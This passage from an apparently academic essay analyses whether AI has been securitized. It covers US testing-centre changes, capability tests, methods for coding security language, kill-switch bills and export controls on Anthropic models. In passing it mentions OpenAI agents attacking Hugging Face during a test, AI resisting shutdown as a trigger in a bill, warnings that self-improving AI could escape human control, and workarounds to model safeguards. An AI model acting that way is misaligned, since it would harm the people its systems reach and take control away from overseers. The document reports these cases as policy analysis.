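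The centre stopped publishing reports at about the same time. Administration officials had told it to pause them while the government carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre could still test models and share results with other agencies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it had still not resumed publishing its research five months later. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

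In October the administration also planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). That month Trump also made the director of national intelligence his "AI czar". PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre has been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following the federal government's decision to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

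In practice, the American institute is more securitized than its British counterpart, even though only the British one has "security" in its name. The American institute stopped publishing, while the British one continued.

### Do capability tests push out older safety standards?

Some critics think both governments are measuring the wrong thing. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, start from how engineers judge nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. Society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers must then show that a particular system, in a particular setting, stays below that level. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that a nuclear plant should expose any one person to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Engineers use similar limits for safety equipment. At the strictest of four standard levels,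 it may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

A capability test measures something different, such as whether a model can find flaws in software or solve a set of puzzles. A high score doesn't show that a hospital or an artillery unit can rely on the model. Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where officials certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements rather than testing vehicles in general. They argue that AI companies and safety organizations have used talk of an arms race with China and of speculative existential risks to replace the established thresholds with capability tests. This leaves technologists to decide how many deaths are acceptable, a decision that Starr thought belonged to elected institutions. Khlaaf and West's main example is the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, but they say Britain's institute has taken a similar approach.

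The best defence of capability tests is that they deal with different dangers from the older risk thresholds. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor valve will stick, but not how often a model will help someone make a weapon, because attackers choose their moment and change their methods when one fails. A capability test can at least show whether the model is able to help. Regulators can still apply the older thresholds to an aircraft or a medical device that contains the same model. On this view, capability tests fill a gap, because nobody had set a threshold for general-purpose chatbots.

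This answer works for the British misuse tests, since passing one doesn't authorize anyone to put a model in a fighter jet, but not where armed forces treat impressive scores as a reason to deploy a model. When Task Force Lima ended, the Pentagon created a unit for "rapid" experimentation, and Khlaaf and West found few details of how it would conduct tests. They also warned that corporate secrecy and military classification together would shield AI from independent scrutiny. More than a year later, the US government told its testing centre to stop publishing.

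### Security by way of the single market

In *The Securitization of the EU's Digital Tech Regulation* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Mügge traced how security concerns entered a field that the EU had mostly treated as a matter of markets and citizens' rights. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the European Commission has no intelligence agency that could test AI. When its officials worry about a foreign supplier or a dangerous technology, they mostly have to use their powers over the single market. In 2020, for example, the Commission and the member states agreed on measures to limit "high-risk" suppliers of 5G equipment, which most people took to mean Huawei and ZTE. Governments could carry out many of these measures through telecoms regulation.

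The EU's AI Act handles security through routine regulation. It exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice that helps them comply covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. Civilian officials in Brussels therefore oversee some of the same dangers that Trump assigned to the NSA. Developers can read the rules, argue that their model doesn't belong in the riskiest class, and go to court if they lose.

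Mügge's case shows that the first question in the table is not fully reliable. Officials with no security mandate can still pursue security aims, and a researcher who checked only which department was in charge would miss those aims. The case also raises the opposite possibility, that the Commission is simply regulating a dangerous product, as it does with chemicals and toys.

### Does a test agreement securitize a model?

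The May 2026 agreements are a hard case for the practice-based approach. If a company gives CAISI a new model before release and staff check whether it could help someone make a pathogen, the staff might be securitizing the model or merely inspecting a product.

Governments inspect medicines before sale, and this is not considered securitization. The agreements are weaker than medicines law, because companies sign them voluntarily and the government gains no power to block a release. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States. The June order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

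On the other hand, a medicines regulator publishes its standards and gives reasons for its decisions, and companies can challenge it in court. It doesn't normally invite national security experts to take part in classified trials. NIST also said the agreements would help the government learn about "the state of international AI competition", among other things, whereas regulators don't test medicines to measure a country's lead over its rivals.

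By the Copenhagen School's standard, the agreement does not securitize the model, since no one suspends a binding rule and the company can refuse. The company may doubt that it is free to refuse, however. Gizmodo notes that earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". But an agreement that a company signs under some pressure is far from an emergency power.

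By the practice-based standard, whether pre-deployment testing is a security practice depends on what the government keeps secret. Keeping the biology questions secret proves little, because publishing them would help the people the testers are worried about. Keeping secret how officials set the threshold is more serious, because companies then can't argue that it is too strict and the public can't argue that it is too lax. That takes the threshold out of ordinary politics even though nobody has declared an emergency. Testing therefore became a security practice more through the June order, which put the NSA's director in charge of the threshold, than through the companies' signatures in May.

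### When every official act counts

A researcher who identifies securitization from a list of signs could end up counting every official act, which is the same problem as Wæver's endless list. Tax offices keep databases, food inspectors test products, and most ministries have information they would prefer not to publish. Basaran was right that ordinary laws can have the same effects as exceptional ones, but it doesn't follow that they usually do.

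The American centre shows how easy it would be to make this mistake, because much of what happened to it has a more ordinary explanation. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST took over temporarily, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports. Some officials thought that the June order gave another group work the centre was already doing. A White House official blamed the October transfers on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. These could all be episodes in a turf war, and government departments also have turf wars over matters unrelated to security, such as farm subsidies.

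One way to avoid the mistake is to look for facts that a turf war struggles to explain. A turf war explains why the staff moved, but it explains much less well why the public reports stopped, because the winner could have kept publishing them and taken the credit. The *Journal* linked the pause to growing fear of cyber-attacks and biological weapons, as we would expect if securitization were under way. The halt in publication is therefore better evidence of securitization than the reorganization is, though it is not conclusive, since officials described it as a pause. If the White House releases its framework and lets the centre publish again under its new managers, the turf war will look like the better explanation.

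## Measuring security language in AI documents and speeches

Because few researchers can watch officials test a model or set a classified threshold, several research groups have tried to measure the securitization of AI from what governments publish. They record how often speakers mention threats and adversaries, or which words they use near "safety". The results can show who makes securitizing moves and in what terms, but they are much weaker evidence of whether those moves succeed.

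### How a text study works

The researcher first chooses a corpus, the set of texts to study, and then prepares a codebook with instructions for the readers (called coders) on what to look for and how to handle doubtful passages. The researcher can draw four codes from securitization theory. The examples below are from the invented minister's speech about AI agents in the power grid, with some plainer alternatives.

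| Code | What the coder asks | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Does the speaker describe a danger to something's survival? | AI agents could shut down the grid for months | The billing chatbot makes mistakes |
| Referent object | What does the speaker say must survive? | The state | Customers' convenience |
| Urgency | Does the speaker say that it will soon be too late? | Only weeks remain to act | The committee should return to this next year |
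| Exceptional measure | Does the speaker ask to break or suspend a binding rule? | Seizing data centres without a warrant | More money for testing |

At least two coders then apply the codebook to the same sample independently. If they often disagree, the findings depend on who read the text, and the codebook needs more work. It makes sense to compare ministries, countries or years only once the coders mostly agree.

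Coders also need to know how much text to label at a time. In June 2025 Beall (2025) told the House of Representatives' select committee on China that the United States was in two races. One was with China, for "an economic, military, and geopolitical edge". The other, towards superintelligence, was "humanity against time and our own creation". His testimony has two referent objects and two threats, so a coder who gave the whole document one label would miss one of each. Counting words would be worse, since he used "race" for both. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of six Senate hearings on AI, coded statements of one to six lines, which seems about right.

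### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells made the most direct attempt to measure the securitization of AI in the United States. They chose 25 "speech acts" from government bodies, from technical organizations and experts, and from CNN and *The New York Times*. They applied 30 codes, some taken from securitization theory and others added after a first reading, and counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together. "Militarization" overlapped with "adversary" 18 times but never with "catastrophic", which overlapped with "control" 41 times.

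Their clearest contrast is between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

| Share of all codings in the document | Commission report | Biden's 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The figures support their view that a body's mandate helps to decide whether it uses the language of threat or of risk.

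They cite the commission's interim report of November 2019, not the final report of 2021 in which Schmidt and Work said America was unprepared. But they count 696 references to China, which seems a lot for the much shorter interim report, so anyone who repeats the study should check which file it used. If it was the interim report, the two documents differ in more than their authors' mandates. One dates from Donald Trump's first term, three years before ChatGPT, and the other from Biden's presidency, a year after it. Comparing two documents cannot show which of these differences mattered. There is a little evidence that the mandate did, because Trump's 2020 order on the use of AI in federal agencies also leaned towards the language of risk.

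Scores also depend on the type of document. An executive order tells agencies what to do, so one about fisheries would probably also score highly on "regulation". The corpus includes a report on AI and national security from the Congressional Research Service, which prepares neutral briefings for legislators. "Militarization" made up 43.7 percent of the report's codings, about four times the commission's share. But explaining to Congress how armies use AI is very different from declaring that the nation's survival is at stake. The briefing's higher score than that of a commission that wanted to mobilize the country suggests that the code measures a text's subject more than its alarm.

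Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also looked for government documents that explicitly dealt with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their corpus cannot show how common security language is in American AI policy. A broader sample can give a very different result. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*, examined 6,421 statements from German parliamentary debates, government consultations and newspapers, and found that most speakers treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation policy.

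A small, hand-picked corpus is enough to show that both threat-based and risk-based language exist in American government texts, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found good examples of each. They also found two texts with no security framing, including a 2024 State Department speech. But 25 texts are too few to estimate how the government as a whole talks, or whether its language is changing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also report no measure of agreement between coders, so it is hard to know whether other readers would have produced the same percentages.

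### What stands next to "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used a program to map which terms occur near each other in official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, covering 2023 to 2025. The program slid a 15-word window through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. In the resulting network, each term is a point, and a line joins two terms that occurred together more often than chance would predict.

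To measure this, they used normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If P(x) is the share of windows that contain one term, P(y) the share that contain the other, and P(x, y) the share that contain both, then

NPMI = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ [−log₂ P(x, y)]

The NPMI score is 1 if two terms occur only together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they never occur together. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 windows, of which 100 contain "safety", 50 contain "stability" and 20 contain both. If the words were unrelated, about 5 windows would contain both. The actual count is four times that, and log₂ 4 is 2. Dividing 2 by −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.64, gives an NPMI of about 0.35.

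Guo and Zhang also calculated how central each term is. Degree centrality is the share of other terms that a term is linked to. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with terms that are themselves well connected, and Guo and Zhang used it to find the mechanisms through which each government acts.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
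| Highest eigenvector centrality | "conformity assessment" (0.455) | "education" (0.437) | "generation/synthesis" (0.484) |
| Closest neighbours of "safety" or *anquan*, by NPMI | "health" (0.517), "security" (0.319) | "robustness" (0.383), "reliability" (0.342) | "stability" (0.242), "evaluation" (0.226) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as something that could disturb social order. Diplomats who agree that "AI safety" is important may therefore have agreed on very little. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability".

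The European result is based on plenty of text, since "health" occurs 83 times, though partly because "health and safety" is a stock phrase in European product law. The American result is much weaker, because "robustness" appears in only 15 windows. A single mention of a word falls into exactly 15 windows as the program slides past it, so American officials apparently used the word once in the entire corpus. The same is true of "reliability", so the claim that Americans understand safety as an engineering property may come from one sentence.

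NPMI is prone to this problem because it favours rare words. In the example above, a word that occurred in only two windows, both with "safety", would score 0.37, more than "stability", which shared 20 windows with "safety". Researchers usually ignore words below some minimum frequency to reduce this problem.

The windows may also cover more text than they appear to. The published scores imply that the American corpus had only about 2,000 windows, although Biden's order alone is several times longer than 2,000 words. The program probably skipped every word not on its list of terms, in which case two "neighbours" could be several sentences apart.

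### One Chinese word for two English ones

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Chinese speakers tell the two apart by context or by adding another word, as in *guojia anquan*, "national security". Translators into English have to choose, so a researcher who always translates *anquan* as "security" will make the same Chinese AI policy documents look more securitized than one who translates it as "safety".

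Guo and Zhang keep *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", as a single term and call it a "super-node" that connects technical matters with political ones. They see this as a sign that the Chinese state does not separate technical safety from national security. They may be right about the state, but a word with both meanings would connect both subjects even if the state did separate them. *Anquan* is also no more central than "safety" in the European and American networks, where "safety" has the same degree centrality (0.286) and "security" is a separate term with further links of its own. If Guo and Zhang had merged the two English words, the combined term would probably have been more central than *anquan*.

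The link with "stability" is more informative, because the meaning of *anquan* doesn't require it. Almost every window that contains "stability" also contains *anquan*. But "stability" seems to appear only about nine times, based on the counts. Someone could read every mention in a few minutes to check what the officials meant, and that would be better evidence than the score.

### Language models as coders

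Two people can code 25 documents by hand but not a million speeches, so researchers increasingly give the codebook to a large language model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tests how well this works by repeating coding tasks from 14 published political science studies. For each task, 13 language models and three human coders labelled the same 100 texts with the same instructions. In addition, 165 online workers labelled smaller samples.

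One task, based on a study by Arias of United Nations speeches, was to identify texts that present climate change as a security matter. The three humans agreed with each other 87.3 percent of the time, which sounds good. But few of the texts fitted the description, and coders who nearly always answer "no" will agree often by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

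The coders disagreed 12.7 percent of the time. Chance alone would have produced disagreement about 22 percent of the time, so alpha was only 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Coders looking for exceptional measures in texts about AI would probably also get a low alpha, because few of those texts ask anyone to suspend a rule.

Except for one older, weaker model, the language models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The models also disagreed with each other much more on the texts that divided the humans. Nakamura and colleagues infer that many disagreements come from unclear texts or instructions, and that researchers should not automatically prefer the human label. When they rewrote the codebook for one of the harder tasks to include clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the humans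 rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

The human coders were the three authors, who did not train together or discuss difficult cases. A well-trained team might have outperformed both them and the models. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that coders are measuring the right thing. People and models can agree perfectly and all be wrong if the codebook counts every mention of the AI Security Institute as security language.

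Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous. If 150 of 1,000 speeches clearly call for exceptional measures and another 100 could be read either way, the researcher would report a share of 15 to 25 percent. This lets readers see how much of a supposed increase depends on borderline cases.

### Parliaments and Congress

Language models can help researchers analyse large collections of speeches. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. A broad word search found 19,411 that might concern AI, and the share of speeches matching the search rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026. The researchers then used a language model to identify and code 5,317 speeches about AI and work. The model agreed with a human coder on whether a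 speech was relevant in 97.8 percent of cases, and in 85.8 percent of a second set chosen to be difficult.

Chueri and Törnberg studied jobs, but a study of securitization could copy two features of their design. They coded what speakers thought AI would do separately from what speakers wanted done about it, and a securitization study could likewise code the threat separately from the exceptional measure. They also hid each speaker's party from the model so that it could not influence the coding. Speakers from governing parties were more likely to present AI as an opportunity, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year. A change of government could therefore alter how ministers talk about AI even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

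More talk about AI does not necessarily mean more alarm. Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland, and found that discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German research centre CAIS (unrelated to the Center for AI Safety), reports that the European Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024.

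*What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 blog post, used one language model to research every member of Congress and another to score their statements, for a few hundred dollars. The instructions separated concern about a risk to humanity from concern about competition with China. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, with no obvious partisan split among them. Most members who spoke about AI had China in mind. The scores are noisy, as the post notes, and the model found no substantial quotes from 151 members. Those members might be unworried, uninterested or quiet, so the results describe only the more vocal members.

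NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* used a similar database but concluded that views of AI were strikingly partisan. Both conclusions could be right, because whether AGI is coming and whether the government should regulate AI are different questions. The article also provides a useful test for a codebook. Representative Andy Barr wrote that AI was "a national security issue, and a China issue". A word search would count this as security language twice. But Barr names no danger to the nation's survival and asks for no exceptional measure in that sentence, so on its own it is not a securitizing move.

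### When "security" means something else

In computing, "security" usually means protecting software and data from intruders. At a June 2026 House hearing, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, the chair listed topics ranging from software flaws and coding tools to the national security risks of Chinese models. A program can't use the word "security" alone to distinguish talk of a faulty password system from talk of a hostile state. Sometimes the two are connected, since a hostile state may exploit the fault, and then even a careful human reader has to check what the speaker says is in danger.

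Names can also distort word counts. A January 2026 exchange in the House of Lords, recorded in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), includes the remark that the AI Security Institute helps the government to identify emerging risks. A word count would record "security" here, but two years earlier a speaker making the same remark would have said "AI Safety Institute". The 2025 renaming alone could therefore produce a sudden rise in counts of British security language.

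Secrecy makes counts of security language understate concern with security. Outside researchers cannot code a classified annex like the one to Biden's 2024 memorandum. When the American testing centre stopped publishing in 2026, a count of security language in its new public reports would have fallen to zero, suggesting that the centre was becoming less concerned with security.

### Looking for the audience in the text

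Most texts record only the speaker, but a hearing transcript also records replies from some of the listeners. In the official transcript of the hearing at which Beall testified (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), Chairman John Moolenaar opened with a national framing, asking whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead the future of AI. But Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda telling Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Representative Dusty Johnson thought the witnesses had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

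Tokuda seems to have accepted Beall's description of the danger, and Johnson seems to have shared his sense of urgency. Neither remark commits anyone to an exceptional measure. Members of a committee on China are also not typical of Congress, and speakers at televised hearings are partly performing for voters. A reader of *What Washington Says About AGI* who works in politics warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

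*C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of questions and answers from congressional hearings, would let researchers study such replies on a larger scale. Researchers could also ask the audience directly. *How New Issues Become Polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 American states and combined their answers with case studies of debates over AI laws. It studied partisanship, but a similar survey could ask legislators which warnings about AI they believe and which ordinary rules they would suspend because of them.

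### A better design

A better study of AI securitization would choose its texts by a rule that doesn't mention security. It might take every speech about AI in several legislatures and every public AI document from a fixed set of ministries. This would include the routine texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mostly left out, so researchers could measure how common security language is.

A defence ministry will always use more military language than an education ministry because their mandates differ, so the researcher should compare each body's language with its own over time. For example, the researcher could compare the weeks before and after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The researcher could also compare how the same ministry writes about AI and about another technology, such as quantum computing. If it describes both in the same way, its language reflects how the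 ministry usually writes more than how it views AI.

Coders would label passages of a few lines, apply each of the four codes separately, and record a securitizing move only when a passage contains both a threat to survival and a call for an exceptional measure. Calls for lasting precaution would have their own label, so that threat-based and risk-based language are counted separately. The codebook would exclude the names of institutions and distinguish computer security from national security. Coders who read Chinese would code Chinese texts in the original and decide from context what *anquan* means each time. Several language models could then label the full corpus, with human coders checking a random sample and the passages on which the models disagree.

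The last step is to record what happened after each securitizing move. For the minister's bill, that would mean recording who replied, how members voted, and whether officials then seized a data centre without a warrant. Most securitizing moves never come to a vote. The researcher should list the result of those moves as unknown, because legislators may quote a speech months later, after an accident, even if nobody answered it at the time.

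## Whether AI has been securitized

Researchers can follow what happens after a securitizing move more easily in the United States than in most countries, because polls, bills and court rulings there are public. By early December 2026 this evidence was mixed, partly because scholars disagree about what counts as success.

### Three tests of success

On the most lenient test, a securitizing move succeeds once its audience agrees that survival is at stake. The stricter test from the 1998 book also requires the audience to tolerate rule-breaking. Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, proposed a different test in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures* (2016). Under it, a move succeeds when someone declares a threat, and that person or someone under their instructions then changes their behaviour and justifies the change by citing the threat. Her test requires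 neither audience consent nor rule-breaking.

Suppose that after parliament rejected her bill, the invented minister used an existing law to post police at data centres, and said the AI agents in the grid were the reason. Floyd would count this as securitization, while a scholar who requires the audience's acceptance would not. Each would reach the opposite verdict if every member of parliament believed the minister but nobody did anything.

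The tests can also give different results for real cases. Altman has warned that AI threatens humanity's existence, and OpenAI has said that it paused training its most capable models. If fear of the models was the reason, the pause seems to count as a successful securitization under Floyd's test, even though no legislature had accepted the claim of a threat. That is a strange way to describe a company's decision about its own product. Still, her test is easier to apply in practice, because what people do is easier to observe than what an audience believes.

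### Worry is not consent

Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64 percent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. It also reported a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

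The Quinnipiac result comes closest to showing that the public accepts the extinction warning. But the pollsters supplied both the threat and the referent object, so respondents only had to say how concerned they were, and "somewhat concerned" is weak evidence of acceptance. The other results are less relevant to the theory, because people can dislike AI or want it to slow down over jobs, schools or electricity bills.

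None of these questions tests for consent to exceptional measures. The nearest evidence is in an August op-ed, *AI is already too powerful*, in which Representative Ted Lieu (2026), a California Democrat, cited 86 percent support among voters for requiring AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. That requirement is a safety feature, like brakes on a car. A better question would ask whether the government should be able to switch off an AI service that millions of people use, without going to court first or publishing its reasons. Many people might say yes, but the 86 percent figure doesn't show that.

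The November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, are also hard to interpret. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that people had called this the "AI election" for a reason. His group's own poll found that 81 percent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. But few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety, and voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats.

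### Three bills in Congress

Legislators introduced several bills in 2026 that would require someone to be able to stop a dangerous AI system, but they disagreed about who should have that power.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Sen. John Kennedy (Republican) | Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
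| Who could order a shutdown | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | The company | The commerce secretary |
| When | After an incident, such as an AI resisting shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | When the company decides to | When a model presents an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as a cyber-attack with 50 or more deaths or serious injuries |
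| Main safeguards | Proportionate response, report to Congress, review by an appeals court | Gives the government no shutdown power | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days; the secretary must justify them at a hearing if the company asks for one; court review |
| Status in early December 2026 | In the House Homeland Security Committee | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September | In House committees; Trahan has published a revised outline |

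Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it would probably not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, whereas the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. The attack helped the sponsors show that AI was dangerous, even though their bill addressed a different kind of accident.

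Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives companies fairly weak protection. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, and it exempts from freedom of information laws any nonpublic information that companies submit. Yet in his op-ed Lieu also compared the power to recalls of contaminated food, toys and cars. He claimed that AI could cause a catastrophe, but presented the measure he was asking for as normal.

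Kennedy's warning was at least as dramatic. He told the Senate that AI able to improve itself might, in the worst case, escape effective human control. But his bill would have left companies in control of the kill switch, so it was closer to a product standard than an emergency power. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets one senator stop a bill. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The bill's failure is therefore weak evidence of what other senators thought. Paul also proposed a bipartisan committee on the risks of superintelligent AI, so he was willing to politicize the issue but not to legislate yet. Kennedy refused because he thought another study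 would cause further delay.

Obernolte and Trahan explicitly resisted a security framing, arguing that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Fidler and Kristoffersen, *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, 2026). Their bill would give most of the work to a new Commerce Department official and to licensed independent auditors. But in one important respect it would give the government more power than Lieu's bill, under which the secretary has to wait for an incident. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes orders that could stop a company from developing a model, or using it internally, before anything has gone wrong. Wilful violations would be crimes.

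The FRONTIER Act has better safeguards, because the secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding of imminent risk. Its emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict an advanced model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors wanted strong powers and kept them out of the security agencies, so anyone who studied only the sponsors' language would underestimate how drastic the bill is.

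Congress has continued in this direction since the elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three serious proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. Before the midterms, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost.

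### Security powers already used on AI

Without waiting for Congress, President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they were training very powerful models, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry to meet defence needs. The requirement was mild despite the law's wartime origins, as Biden did not take over any data centres or tell companies what to build. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a detailed rule on reporting.

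The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was harsher. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, restricting its own use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider it a national security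 risk to keep building Claude into its systems.

The government used a security power against an AI company, but this had little to do with the danger that Hinton or Bengio describes. The company wanted limits on military AI, and the government treated its insistence on them as part of the problem. If the dispute is evidence of securitization, the nation is the referent object and an unreliable supplier is the threat.

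The clearest use of an exceptional measure came on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). KIRO 7's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply, in the same week that it had widely released Fable. The government was apparently worried about ways to get round the models' safeguards, but Anthropic called these workarounds minor and common to other companies' models.

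Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that Lutnick probably relied on a power to require licences for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department regularly uses this power in private letters to chip exporters, but its use against Anthropic was broader than any before, and the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) observes that he had extended laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

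Lutnick did not try to persuade Congress or the public first, so the directive fits the audience-based tests badly. It fits Floyd's better, since an official acted and cited national security. But her test also requires him to justify the action by the threat he had declared, which outsiders can't check if he keeps the reasons secret. Lieu's reaction is some evidence of what legislators will tolerate. He complained that the government had improvised with "a blunt trade instrument", but he wanted it to have a better one.

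### Grounded aircraft and suspended medicines

A government can suddenly stop the use of a product without taking an exceptional measure. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing billions of dollars. In 1977 the US health secretary suspended approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug, as an imminent hazard to public health. Both the agency and the secretary acted quickly, under laws written for dangerous products, and publicly explained the danger. Few people would call either decision securitization.

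By this comparison Biden's reporting requirement was an ordinary measure, because drug companies and aircraft makers also have to report safety problems, though its legal basis was unusual. Kennedy's bill is ordinary too. The FRONTIER Act is close to the medicines model, with an imminent danger, a written finding and a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act would also create a power with legal limits, but its orders don't expire, so a careless or vindictive secretary could abuse it more easily.

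The supply chain designations are harder to classify. Any customer may refuse to buy software whose terms it dislikes, but most can't also restrict how other companies use it. One judge found that the Pentagon had exceeded the law, which is good evidence that it broke a rule, but also that a court could still enforce that rule. The June directive was exceptional, because officials used a law about weapons to cut off a commercial product and never told the public what standard the models had failed to meet.

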